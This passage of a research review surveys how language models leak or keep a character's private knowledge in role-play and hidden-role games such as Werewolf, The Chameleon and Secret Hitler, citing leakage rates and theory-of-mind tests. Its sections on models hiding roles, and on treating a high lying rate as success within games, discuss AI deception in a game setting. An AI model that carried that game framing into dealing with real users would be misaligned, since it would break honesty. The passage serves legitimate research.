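A result by Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, runs in the opposite direction. SPASM is a system for generating conversations between a simulated client and a responder (to keep the two from getting mixed up, it relabels the transcript from each speaker's point of view). In an appendix, Luo and Laban compare one-shot generation, where the same prompt and settings apply to the whole conversation, with per-role generation, where each role may have its own. Let $F_{\text{one}}$ and $F_{\text{multi}}$ be the sets of conversation distributions that the two methods can produce with a given model. Then

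$$F_{\text{one}} \subseteq F_{\text{multi}}$$

In the proof, both roles get the same prompt and settings as the one-shot version. A model writes a script one token at a time in either case, so splitting it into turns changes nothing if the prompt and the earlier text are the same.

Luo and Laban write that per-role generation "strictly contains" the one-shot version, but their proof shows only that it can do at least as much. To show that it can do more, they would need an example of a distribution that per-role generation can produce and no single prompt can. They also point out that their result doesn't mean per-role generation gives better data. The result also doesn't support replacing separate contexts with a script, which would require one-shot generation to contain per-role generation.

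When roles have secrets, the proof works by giving every role everyone's secrets, so using a separate call for each role does not protect those secrets on its own.

This also helps to explain the bargaining results of Zhou and colleagues. SCRIPT scored significantly higher than MINDREADERS, although both used the same models, facts and randomness setting. If the order of speakers was also the same, the difference must come from the prompts rather than the number of calls. In SCRIPT, the model has instructions to finish a scene as an "independent scriptwriter", while in MINDREADERS it has instructions to be Donovan, pursue his goal and leave if he gets bored.

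## Can a model that sees the whole scene speak as a character who does not?

The MINDREADERS prompts gave the model Benjamin's list of friends without any sign that Donovan couldn't know it. Zhang ran a stricter test of the full-view arrangement. In Zhang's scenes, the context contains a secret and a note that the character can't hear, see or understand it, and a companion then asks the character about it. The preprint has a single author and appeared in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. It is still the most direct evidence on whether a model can keep what a character doesn't know out of that character's speech.

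### One scene from prompt to reply

The scene with the glove in the church begins with an instruction to play Mira Sen, a volunteer in an invented coastal district, and to answer her companion in one short spoken turn. Her character sheet describes her as practical, polite and reliant on her own observations. A record of the scene follows in JSON, a plain-text format for labeled data. It contains Alex's remark, in English, and a field named "audible_to_Mira Sen" set to "false". Her companion then asks what information she got about the item and its location.

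Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, has Mira reply that Alex mentioned a glove in the church, though he "wasn't speaking to me directly". In the twin scene, she says the same about the broom in the stairwell. When the model reads the same character sheet and scene as an evaluator in a separate call, it correctly answers that Mira did not hear the remark. If the field reads "true" instead, it answers that she did, and Mira passes on the location, as she is entitled to.

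The field seems to have had some effect on the leaked reply, since Mira explains that Alex wasn't talking to her. But her explanation implies that she overheard Alex, which the record rules out.

### What the characters gave away

The preprint covers 480 scenes, each with a twin. Most of the results come from 11 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. All 11 are small by current standards, with at most 40 billion weights each.

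Study 1 uses 96 basic scenes, each in three languages, with three characters from a role-playing game. Someone speaks near the character, either in English that the character can't hear or in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, which the character doesn't know. A companion who missed the remark then asks about it. The models understood the foreign speech, since in a separate test each translated both the object and the place in the remark at least 85% of the time in every language.

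Net use is how often replies name the hidden fact minus how often they name the twin's. It was 66.7 points when the character couldn't understand the speech and 72.2 points when the character couldn't hear it. Every model's net use was above 45 points in both conditions. In one scene, Google's Gemma-4-31B had its character describe a conversation out of earshot as "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer". Net use for unknown languages was lower, at 50.1 points, in runs with original characters in a present-day setting, but those runs also used different scenes.

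Study 2 reduces the record to a single event and adds two more reasons why the character might lack the fact. Zhang first ran 96 scenes to explore and then 96 new ones to confirm the results, with characters from invented communities that no model could remember from training. The confirmation scenes gave these averages over the 11 models:

| Why the character lacks the fact | Net use (points) |
|---|---|
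| Somebody said it out of earshot | 74.7 |
| Somebody said it in a language the character doesn't know | 35.6 |
| Somebody hid the item out of sight | 60.6 |
| Somebody sent it to another person in a private message | 72.0 |

The private messages match the games most closely, because the werewolves' night talk is in effect a private message that Dora never gets.

The models differ widely, which the averages do not show. Across these four conditions, Gemma-4-31B stayed between 0 and 22.4 points, while Nemotron-3-Nano ranged from 66.4 to 99.0. A model may keep one kind of secret and give away another. Mistral-Small-24B almost never used speech in a language its character did not know, but in most replies it repeated private messages and speech its character had not heard. Gemma-4-12B scored 79 points for leaking private messages but only 24 for leaking hidden actions.

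Zhang tested four of the models further. With four neutral exchanges between the event and the question, net use was still between 51 and 71 points. For speech in an unknown language, net use rose from 42.6 to 58.2. The event stayed in the context, so the models didn't have to remember it, but moving the conversation on is evidently not enough to stop them from using private information.

These four models also took the search test. Changing the place named in a private message that the character never received shifted the choice by 55.5 points. When the place was instead named in speech the character couldn't hear, the shift was 63.3 points, and it didn't depend much on which place the prompt listed first.

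### Most proprietary models kept the boundary

Zhang also tested six proprietary models, available only through a company's service, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model. Zhang ran these seven models only on the core conditions of Study 1 and always had the companion ask what the speakers had said, the question that produces the most leakage. On the same prompts, the 11 smaller models averaged 82 points for unknown languages and 87 for unheard speech, so these are the right figures to compare with the table.

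| Model | Languages listed | Flag: not understood | Languages listed, plus a sentence | Flag: not audible | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 35.8 | 21.7 | 8.0 | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 99.0% |
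| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 43.4 | 21.2 | 78.3 | 93.8% |

Under "languages listed", the scene record includes only the languages the character speaks, and the model has to work out the rest. The flags explicitly mark speech the character didn't understand or couldn't hear. The added sentence states in plain English that the character doesn't speak the language.

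Each leakage figure comes from 576 replies, so 0.2 percentage points is one reply. Five of the six proprietary models had leakage rates close to zero in most conditions. They also passed on nearly everything the character was allowed to know, so they weren't just refusing to answer.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the exception. It correctly answered 96.5% of the evaluator's questions about what the character could hear and understand, so misreading the scene explains little of its leakage. It leaked somewhat more with a direct flag than with a list of languages, whereas the flag reduced leakage for most of the other leaky models. Zhang ran the proprietary models at the lowest reasoning setting that each service allowed. With high reasoning effort, Sonnet's net use with the languages listed fell from 26.0 to 3.0, and it still passed on all the permitted facts. Zhang didn't run the other proprietary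 models at high effort.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro behaved much more like the smaller open-weight models, so being large isn't enough for a model to keep each role's private information separate. The other results show that a model can do this, but not which part of its training taught it to.

### Stating the boundary and crossing it

The models' answers to the evaluator's questions suggest that misunderstanding who can hear what is an unlikely cause of the leaks for most models. In the unknown-language scenes, 10 of the 11 open-weight models were right 87% to 100% of the time about whether the character could understand the speech. In the scenes with correct answers, net use was 68.4 points, slightly above the overall 66.7. In Study 2, replies paired with a correct answer also leaked as much as the average.

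A few models were exceptions. In all 288 scenes, GLM-4.7-Flash wrongly answered that the character understood the foreign speech. For unheard speech, Phi-4 answered correctly in only 34% of scenes and Nemotron-3-Nano in 54%. Part of these models' leakage therefore comes from misreading the record.

Occasionally a model has its character deny having information and then reveal some of it in the same reply. One character, asked about two people discussing an envelope, says, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

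Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, had already found a similar gap in questions about very short stories. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with moldy chips inside and walks to the supermarket cashier. A model has to answer whether Mary is aware of the mold, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. It answers the same three kinds of question about each of the 1,147 stories. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time.

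GPT-5, released in 2025, was right 98.5% of the time about what the person knew, 64.4% about what she would do and 40.0% about whether her action was reasonable. Llama-3.1-405B, an older open model, scored 97.8%, 58.2% and 10.0%. A score of 10% is much worse than guessing, and means the model nearly always judged Mary as if she knew about the mold, even though it had just answered that she didn't. In these errors, as in leakage, the reader's knowledge passes to the character.

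Asking a model to think step by step didn't reliably help, because the steps could overlook what the character didn't know. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbor sees her carrying it. GPT-4o reasoned that the snake was dangerous and concluded that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control, without addressing how the neighbor could know about the snake.

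Reminding a model of its own answer about what the person knew helped much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting what the person would do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging whether that behavior was reasonable. But Llama-3.1-405B still scored only 25.8% on judging the behavior, even with the reminder.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B was right about what people in the SimpleToM stories knew 99.4% of the time, but right about what they would do only 28.9% of the time. They considered two explanations for this gap. A model may lack the ability to get from what people know to what they will do, or it may have the ability but not use it unless something in the prompt calls for it. A reminder raised accuracy on behavior to 63.2%, and a few steps of extra training on an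 answered question from the same family of stories brought it to 69.7%.

This favors the second explanation, although Saxena and colleagues caution that such gains don't prove the knowledge was already in the model. Putting the answered question in the prompt instead raised accuracy on behavior to 66.0%, but accuracy on judging whether the behavior was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% on knowledge and 38.5% on behavior for the same model, so the size of the gap probably also depends on the testing procedure.

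*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), an older test, covers the step before speaking as a character, working out who knows what. In one of its conversations, Kailey goes to get coffee while the others talk about Linda's golden retriever. The model reads the whole conversation, then answers what breed Kailey would think the dog is, who knows the breed, and several variations of these questions. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got every question in a set right 26.6% of the time at best, compared with 87.5% for graduate students. When listing the people who knew a fact, models more often included someone who had missed it than left out someone who had heard it.

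Zhang's scenes mostly record who can hear or see what, so the model rarely has to infer this. Even then, most of the open-weight models have the character say the secret. SimpleToM and FANToM test models with questions about a character, so they don't measure leakage in a role's own speech. But their results make it more plausible that the failure is general rather than specific to role-play prompts.

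### The human curse of knowledge

People have a similar difficulty setting aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less. Psychologists call this the *curse of knowledge*.

Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, tested adults with a story about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and rearranges all of them, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Those who knew the violin was in the red container gave that container 34% on average, compared with 23% among those who knew only that Denise had moved the violin. Knowing that the violin was in a container in some other spot had no clear effect.

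Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) found a smaller effect when they repeated the experiment seven times, with 3,074 participants in total (*Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*). They estimated an effect size (the difference between the groups divided by the spread of individual answers) of 0.20, compared with 0.469 in the original. In their largest experiment, the two groups gave the red container 22% and 17%. They doubt that an effect this small matters much in everyday life.

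In both this experiment and Zhang's search test, the question is where somebody will look for an object. Knowing the object's location shifted people's estimates by about 5 to 11 points, while the hidden fact shifted four models' choices by 49 to 63 points. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the people estimated probabilities for someone else and the models chose on behalf of a character. Zhang also compares two opposite facts, whereas the psychologists compare knowledge with ignorance. But the effect in models is still far larger than the human one it is named after, and it may have a different cause.

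Human speakers and readers resemble the models in one respect. They often assume that another person shares their knowledge even after their attention is drawn to that person's ignorance. *Lifting the curse of knowing* (Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments with stories in which Tom finds a dance class dull and leaves Eileen a message that he can't think of a better way to spend his Tuesday evenings. Eileen hasn't heard how the class went, so she has no reason to think he is being sarcastic. In an earlier study by the same group, participants first stated what the person in Eileen's position knew, and the experimenters corrected them if they were wrong. The participants still expected her to notice the sarcasm. In the 2021 study, participants became less biased in later stories only if they had read how the listener took the message. Telling them whether their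 estimates were right didn't help.

*Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* found the same in speech. Speakers who were told to think about the listener's perspective mentioned private information just as often as speakers who were not.

Not having the knowledge works better. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that young children are as likely as older ones to pass a test like Vicki's if they don't know where the object really is. Giving each character a separate context likewise keeps the secret from the model when it plays a character who doesn't know it.

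### The wording of the boundary

How the prompt states the boundary makes a large difference. These are the averages for the 11 open-weight models in Study 1, three of them derived from the differences Zhang reports.

| What the prompt contains | Net use (points) |
|---|---|
| A list of the languages the character speaks | 66.7 |
| A flag on the speech: not understood | 45.1 |
| The list, plus a sentence that the character doesn't speak the language | 34.0 |
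| A flag on the speech: not audible | 72.2 |
| The flag, plus narration that the character can't hear | 46.4 |

The list of languages alone hardly affected how the models wrote the character. In three groups of characters, adding it to a record that didn't mention languages changed net use by between −4.5 and +1.4 points. But the models could use the list when the evaluator asked about it.

In the table, whether unheard or foreign speech leaks more depends on how each boundary is stated, so the results don't establish that models handle hearing worse than language. When a flag states each boundary, unheard speech leaks 27.1 points more than foreign speech. But when narration states that the character can't hear and only a list of languages implies that the character can't understand, foreign speech leaks 20.3 points more. Zhang therefore stated all four kinds of boundary in the same ways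 in Study 2. There, replacing a direct flag with a list of who perceived the event raised leakage by 18 to 33 points for speech and hidden actions, but by only 3.4 points for private messages.

A prompt may state the boundary without telling the model to respect it, but that omission explains only part of the leakage. When Zhang added a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand, net use fell by about 20 points from 82 and 87 but stayed above 60. Permitted use also fell, by 9 points. In a separate test, an instruction to preserve knowledge boundaries roughly halved the leakage for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B but had no effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which leaked at about 84 points with or without it.

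### The layout of the prompt

Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B produced the most surprising result. They leaked unheard speech at 51 and 60 points in Study 1, but at only 4 and 9 in the first half of Study 2, so they seemed to have solved the problem even though the boundary was the same.

To find out why, Zhang replaced one part of Study 2's prompts at a time with the corresponding part from Study 1. The parts were the general instructions, the character sheet, the layout of the scene record and the companion's question. The table gives net use of unheard speech for five of the models when the companion asked what the character had learned.

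| Model | Study 2 prompt | Instructions replaced | Sheet replaced | Layout replaced | Question replaced | All four replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 62 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 10 | 68 | 19 | 9 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 26 | 70 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | not tested | 0 | 0 | not tested | 21 |

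Changing the record's layout took Gemma-4-31B from never leaking to leaking in most replies. The character sheet mattered most for Qwen3.8-27B, and the question for Falcon-H1-34B. These effects carried over to 96 new scenes, where the layout took Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 96 points and the character sheet took Qwen3.8-27B from 6 to 72. When the character was allowed to hear the speech, the open-weight models' average use of it stayed between 80% and 100% in every version, so the changes specifically affected how they handled secrets.

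The effects also aren't simply additive. Replacing the character sheet or the layout alone didn't change Gemini 3.1 Pro's leakage, but replacing all four parts raised it to 21 points. Sonnet leaked slightly less with all four replaced than with only the sheet replaced. In the other direction, from Study 1's prompts toward Study 2's, three changes together still left Gemma-4-31B at 50 points for unheard speech.

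The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point in both formats. That makes their low rates in Study 1 more convincing, although only two formats were tested. For the remaining models, the leakage rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. A game developer can't rely on a low published rate if the game records its scenes in a different format.

### Framing, reasoning and size

Zhang suggests that the leak comes from the text models are trained on. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and mention what a character failed to notice, so a model trained on them learns to write as someone who sees everything. If this is right, asking the model to write Mira's line as the author of the scene should produce about as much leakage as asking it to speak as Mira.

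That is roughly what happened. As authors, the models leaked at 76 points for unknown languages and 81 for unheard speech, compared with 82 and 87 in role-play. As narrators, who may tell the reader anything, they stated the hidden content at 95 and 97 points. The result fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the author and role-play prompts contain the same secret. A model that largely ignored who was supposed to be speaking, for whatever reason, would also leak about equally under both.

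Written reasoning before the reply (often called thinking) helped some models and not others. Across seven open-weight models, it made no clear difference on average to leakage of speech in unknown languages (+0.8 points, within the margin of error). It lowered leakage of unheard speech by 8.5 points, but nearly all of this came from Qwen3.8-27B, whose leakage fell from 73 to 18 points while its permitted use rose from 61% to 100%. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse, with leakage for unknown languages rising from 63 to 89 points. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", then gave the location of the wallet in its reply. Together with Sonnet's improvement at high effort, these results suggest that the content of the reasoning matters more than whether there is any.

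Larger models did not generally leak less. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use for unknown languages rose from 13.9 points in the model with 0.8 billion weights (0.8B) to 82.7 in the 9B model. In the Gemma-4 family, it rose from 12.8 points in the smallest model to 69.7 in the 12B model, then fell to 45.7 in the 31B model. With a direct flag, Gemma-4-31B leaked at only 3.1 points. The smallest models' low rates don't necessarily show that they can keep information private, because a model that can't pick the relevant fact out of the scene can't leak it.

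### From short scenes to games

Zhang's scenes are short, come from templates and each contain only one hidden fact. A game of Werewolf has seven cards, the night talk and several days of argument. It isn't obvious whether a longer context makes leakage more or less likely.

Leaks do occur in longer stories. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested models on interactive narratives based on films, with written rules about when characters learn things. In the *Halloween* story, Laurie must not be aware of Michael before he escapes from the sanitarium, but the model had her call out his name. In the *Toy Story* one, no toy has heard of Buzz Lightyear yet, but the model wrote in the narration that nothing revealed his presence. The training data probably covered both films, so the names could have come from either the weights or the context.

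The same difficulty arises with characters from novels. *Staying In Character* (2026) calls it "factual overreach" when a role states true facts from the book that the character could not know, and provides 4,386 multiple-choice questions to test for it. Zhang's invented communities avoid this problem because the prompt is the model's only source for where Mira's glove is.

A bigger difference from the games is that nobody in these scenes gains anything from the secret. Mira's companion just wants to know what was said. In Werewolf, Dora's side is more likely to win if she votes for Boris, and in a negotiation, a buyer saves money by using the seller's lowest price. An instruction to win could push a model to use whatever is in its context. But these games depend on secrecy, and their rules might remind the model to keep the roles apart. Zhang's results don't show which effect is stronger.

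The experiments also measure only what models write. A model that has Mira answer "I didn't hear anything" may have inferred what she knows and based the answer on that. Or it may have learned to avoid repeating text next to a field with the value "false". The second possibility would explain why Gemma-4-31B revealed the secret in one layout but not in another, but testing it would require examining the model's internal activity.

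## What do Werewolf, Avalon and Chameleon games show?

Most experiments with these games give each role a separate context, so their rates mostly measure self-disclosure and deduction. The experiments still show how much a role can learn by permitted means, which a test for leakage has to allow for.

### Private facts in Werewolf and Avalon

In the Werewolf game that Xu and colleagues built around GPT-3.5, each player's prompt contains that player's private facts in a card and a private summary. In the printed example, the witch's summary records that she saved another player with her antidote and still has her poison. The other players should see only what she says aloud. Because the prompt also asks for step-by-step reasoning, the software has to separate her thoughts from her speech. If it sent both to the other players, her reasoning would expose her even if her speech was careful.

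A small mistake can break this arrangement. The published outline of the prompt shows the speaker's card next to the name for each earlier speech, as in "P1 (Werewolf)". These labels are probably notes for the reader, since italics are comments according to the caption. If they had been in the real prompt, every villager would have played in the full-view arrangement.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) cites AvalonBench, a 2023 Avalon test by Light and colleagues. ChatGPT won 22% of games on the loyal side against evil players that followed fixed rules, while a rule-based program won 38% in the same role. ChatGPT played only one side, so this result can't show whether it keeps two opposing roles apart. Researchers have also designed prompting methods for Avalon, such as ReCon (Wang and colleagues, 2023), to improve how agents play.

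### How much a clue gives away

The Chameleon is better suited to measuring disclosure because it has one secret word and each player gives a one-word clue. Karabag and colleagues started a new conversation for each of four players, offered 16 possible secret words and left out the discussion before the vote. In one set of games, the same model played all four players.

The players who know the word have to prove this to each other without helping the chameleon. To see how well they should do, Karabag and colleagues first consider players who ignore the secret word, give meaningless clues and all vote for player 1. With $N$ players and $K$ words, they win with probability

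$$\frac{1}{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

because player 1 has to be the chameleon and the chameleon then has to guess wrong. With four players and 16 words, this is 23%. Voting at random would work equally well, so no skill is necessary to reach it.

If the clues are almost the same whatever the secret word is, the players can hardly do better than this. If the clues clearly distinguish the words, the chameleon can combine them, and the other players' chance of winning shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. Karabag and colleagues therefore construct a strategy in between. Each player names a set of words that still contains the secret one, leaving out $l$ words from the previous player's set. The chameleon must leave out words too, without knowing which one to keep. If the secret word is among them, everyone else can tell who the chameleon is, although the chameleon also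 learns that it was one of those $l$ words. When $K = l(N+1)$, the players win with probability at least

$$\frac{\ln(N+1)+0.4}{N}\cdot\frac{l-1}{l}$$

With four players and 15 words, each player leaves out three words, and the bound is 33%. In the real game, players can't agree on a strategy beforehand or name sets of words, so expecting 33% from a model would be unfair. But a model should at least reach 23%, which requires no skill.

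None did. These are the results when one model played all four roles, from up to 100 games each:

| Model in all four seats | Chameleon caught | Chameleon guesses the word after being caught | Other players win |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |

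The models caught the chameleon more often than the 25% expected from random votes, but their clues had already revealed the secret word. Qwen3 caught the fewest chameleons, but its players who knew the word still did best because its chameleon was the worst at guessing it.

One of Llama's games shows how much a single clue can reveal. The category was fast food chains, the secret word was Burger King, and the clues were "Whopper", "Bun" and "Patty". Before any clue, each of the 16 chains has a probability of 1/16, or about 6%. After a clue $r$, the probability of chain $w$ is

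$$P(w \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid w)}{\sum_{w'} P(r \mid w')}$$

where the sum runs over all 16 chains. The Whopper is Burger King's own burger, so a player with any other secret word would be very unlikely to say it, and the probability of Burger King jumps to nearly 100%. Now suppose the clue had been "Sandwich", and that players would be equally likely to say this for eight of the chains and would never say it for the others. Burger King's probability would then rise only to 1/8. On the leakage score that Avsian and Heck use, "Whopper" gets about 1 and "Sandwich" gets 0.07. But a chameleon who knows only the category could also say "Sandwich", and it would suit the secret word half the time. The vaguer clue protects the word better but is weaker evidence that the speaker knows it.

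Karabag and colleagues found a direction in Llama's internal activity that tracks how revealing the model has been told to be, and they pushed the activity toward concealment. Llama then gave clues such as "sandwich" for Burger King. Chameleons who were caught guessed the secret word 48% of the time, down from 86%. Telling the model to be as cryptic as possible, without changing its activity, lowered the rate only to 68%. However, when the activity was changed, the other players caught the chameleon in just 21% of games, down from 44%, so their win rate rose only from 6% to 11%.

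Most of the leak comes from the first clue. A GPT-4.1 chameleon guessed the word about 85% of the time from the first clue alone and about 95% of the time from all three. It did much worse when given a later player's clue instead of the first. Karabag and colleagues suggest that later players may respond to how much the group has already revealed by giving more guarded clues. A simpler explanation is that the first player has already used the most obvious clue.

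A chameleon might also guess well because it is the same model as the players giving the clues. Karabag and colleagues used a search engine to check how much the clues reveal to an outsider. For each possible word, they divided the number of pages containing both the word and the clue by the number of pages containing the word, and multiplied these ratios when there were several clues. In games between copies of GPT-4o, this crude method picked the right word about 40% of the time after one clue. Much of what the clues reveal is therefore available to a guesser that doesn't share the model's weights.

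### Naming the word in the discussion

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) restores the discussion and tests ten models on 22 games. The models range from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5-mini, and all are small or old by current standards. The software labels every message as public, private or for one team, and delivers it only to players entitled to see it. In the main tournament, the two sides of a hidden-role game were always different models, so when the Citizens (the players who know the word) reveal it to the Chameleon, the secret passes from one model to another rather than between two roles of the same model.

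Five of the ten models at least sometimes gave the secret word itself as their clue. Qwen3-1.7B did this in every game. In one game, the category was "weather event", and all four Citizens gave the secret word, "sleet", as their clue.

GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never made this mistake, but while discussing who the Chameleon was, GPT-5-mini named the word in 70% of its games and GPT-4o in 96%. In one game, GPT-5-mini's Citizens gave the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout". One Citizen then tried to show that the clues were consistent by explaining that all four "point to rugby", which told the Chameleon the word.

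In games where no clue gave the word away, a Chameleon who got caught guessed it 63% of the time if someone had named it in the discussion and 15% of the time if nobody had. Naming the word obviously helps the Chameleon, but these figures don't show by how much, because games in which nobody names it may also have vaguer clues or worse guessers. The 15% is very low compared with the 71% to 100% that Karabag and colleagues found without any discussion. Both studies used 16 possible words, so the models and the quality of the clues probably explain much of the difference. Some Chameleons may have guessed wrong after hearing the word because they didn't recognize it as the answer. When He and colleagues checked 40 of the games with disclosures by hand, they found four in which the word was mentioned only as one possibility.

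The prompt may also have contributed. It doesn't warn the Citizens that the Chameleon reads their messages, although the rules list the Chameleon among the players in the discussion and its messages appear in the transcript. Repeating the games with a one-sentence warning would show whether the Citizens were careless or had failed to work out that the Chameleon could read their messages.

The models had similar trouble in Spyfall, where everyone except a spy knows a shared location. When playing on the side that knew the location, six models named it in 19% to 82% of their games. But in 15 of the 91 games where this happened, the spy had named it first and another player repeated it. Leaving out those disclosures lowers the range to 11% to 78%. This correction matters because a spy can deduce the location without anyone naming it, and searching the transcript for the word doesn't show who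 said it first.

Keeping a secret in these games seems to have more to do with tracking who knows what than with general knowledge. Across the ten models, secret-keeping in The Chameleon and Spyfall correlated at 0.85 and 0.91 with scores on FANToM, the test about people who miss part of a conversation. The correlations with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning were only 0.34 to 0.51. Ten models are a small sample, but the result makes sense, since a Citizen who forgets that the Chameleon lacks the word has no reason to avoid saying it.

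### When good deduction looks like leakage

In Werewolf, GPT-5-mini's villagers, including those with special roles, cast 77% of their daytime votes for a werewolf, compared with 39% expected from random voting. The villagers could not see the werewolves' cards, so the difference should come from the public discussion and, for the seer, from private inspections.

He and colleagues tested where this accuracy comes from by replaying the same deals without discussion. Across all the models, the seer, who learns cards by inspecting players at night, still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time. The other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as random voting. If the software had been passing them the cards, their accuracy should have stayed above chance.

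The discussion might also have helped the villagers just by making the models reason before voting. He and colleagues therefore replaced each discussion turn with reasoning that no other player could see. The werewolves won 69% of these games, compared with 73% without discussion and 56% with it. So most of the villagers' gain from discussion came from what other players said.

In one game of Undercover, a player said something that would look like leakage to anyone who didn't know what was in each prompt. Most players in Undercover hold one word, a minority hold a similar one, and nobody knows which group they are in. Here the majority's word was "telescope", and two GPT-5-mini players held "microscope". After somebody said that you might find the object at an observatory, one of the two said, "I would bring this to an observatory to study distant objects in the sky." The player was describing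 the majority's word, but had worked it out from the public hint, and the minority went on to win.

Some models can also partly work out who the hidden spies are in The Resistance, the game on which Avalon is based. Loyal players take turns proposing teams for missions and have to keep spies off them. The three GPT models proposed teams that contained a spy 43% to 53% of the time, compared with 79% for random teams. Most of the open-weight models stayed close to the random rate.

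He and colleagues also ran some games in which one model controlled every player, with a separate context for each. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games against other models but only 37% against villagers played by GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini also voted for werewolves more accurately than any other model in the tournament. Win rates can't show whether its werewolves won less often because they faced better opponents or because copies of a model can detect each other's deception.

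### How long does a role stay hidden?

A player in The Chameleon has to protect the word for one round, while players in Secret Hitler have to hide their roles for much longer. With five players, three are liberals, one is a fascist and one is Hitler, who is on the fascist side. Each round, the players elect a president and a chancellor, who secretly discard cards and then enact a liberal or fascist policy. A fascist who enacts a fascist policy can claim to have had only fascist cards.

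Bauer gave each player a separate agent and defined the Deception Retention Rate, which measures how well a role stays hidden. After each round, the other players privately guess the role of a player on the fascist side. An answer of "liberal" or "unknown" scores 1, the correct role scores 0, and mistaking a fascist for Hitler or the reverse scores 0.5. The rate is the average of these scores.

If four players answer "liberal", "unknown", "unknown" and "Hitler" when asked about a fascist, the rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4, or 87.5%, although only one of them believed the fascist was a liberal. A player can therefore score well because the others are bad at identifying roles or answer "unknown". Asking the same question about real liberals and comparing the answers would help.

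Bauer concludes that models playing fascists fail to sustain their deception, and that this made games roughly 40% shorter than games between humans. Game length is only an indirect sign of how long a role stays hidden, since a game can also end early because one side enacts its policies quickly. The shorter games still suggest that models of the generation Bauer tested, which includes Llama 3.1 70B, struggle to hide a role over many rounds.

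Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a private memory improved the models' play, and win rates for the fascist roles were up to 23.2% worse. According to Bauer, the written reasoning can leak information that harms deceptive roles. Separating a model's private reasoning from its speech in the software is therefore not enough if the model then repeats that reasoning when it speaks.

Actions can also reveal a player's role. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write itself a strategy guide for The Resistance from the rules alone. The guide's strategy for spies was to sabotage every mission that both of them were on, which exposed them both. Spies who followed it won one game out of 60. A similar guide for Werewolf included the tactic of calling a test vote against a player to see who would defend them. In 95% of games, both werewolves did this on the first day, and the villagers, who hadn't read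 the guide, cast 82% of their votes against the werewolves.

In *BEHONEST*, Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024) assigned models the role of a werewolf in 162 test cases and counted how often the models pretended not to be one. They call this the lying rate and treat a high rate as a failure of honesty. For keeping a secret, though, a high rate is a success, because a werewolf who won't lie is easy to catch. The lying rate measures only whether the werewolf hides its own role. Even if the prompt included every player's role, the rate wouldn't show whether another player had used a role it wasn't supposed to know.

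### What a game inside one context would add

None of these studies reports how often one role uses another role's card when both are in the same context, and the rate can't be inferred from their results. GPT-4o named the secret word in 96% of its discussions, but it did so when playing Citizens, who were entitled to know the word. The same model might still play a villager who ignores a werewolf's card, or it might play a werewolf who hides his card perfectly while the villagers act on it anyway. Zhang's test with private messages comes closer to measuring this, but nobody in those scenes was trying to win a game.

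One could test for leakage by swapping the werewolves' cards in a full-view prompt and seeing whether a villager's vote changes. The Werewolf games that He and colleagues played without discussion would suit this test well. After a discussion, GPT-5-mini's villagers vote for a werewolf 77% of the time, so leakage could add at most 23 percentage points. Without discussion, ordinary villagers vote for a werewolf at about the random rate of 41%, so a leak would be much easier to see.

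## What do negotiations between copies of one model show?

In a negotiation, the secret is often a number, such as the highest price a buyer can pay. Researchers can measure how often a party reveals its number and whether the others do better once they know it. As in most studies of Werewolf and The Chameleon, each party has a separate context, so the leak rates mostly measure self-disclosure.

### Six parties and a sports complex

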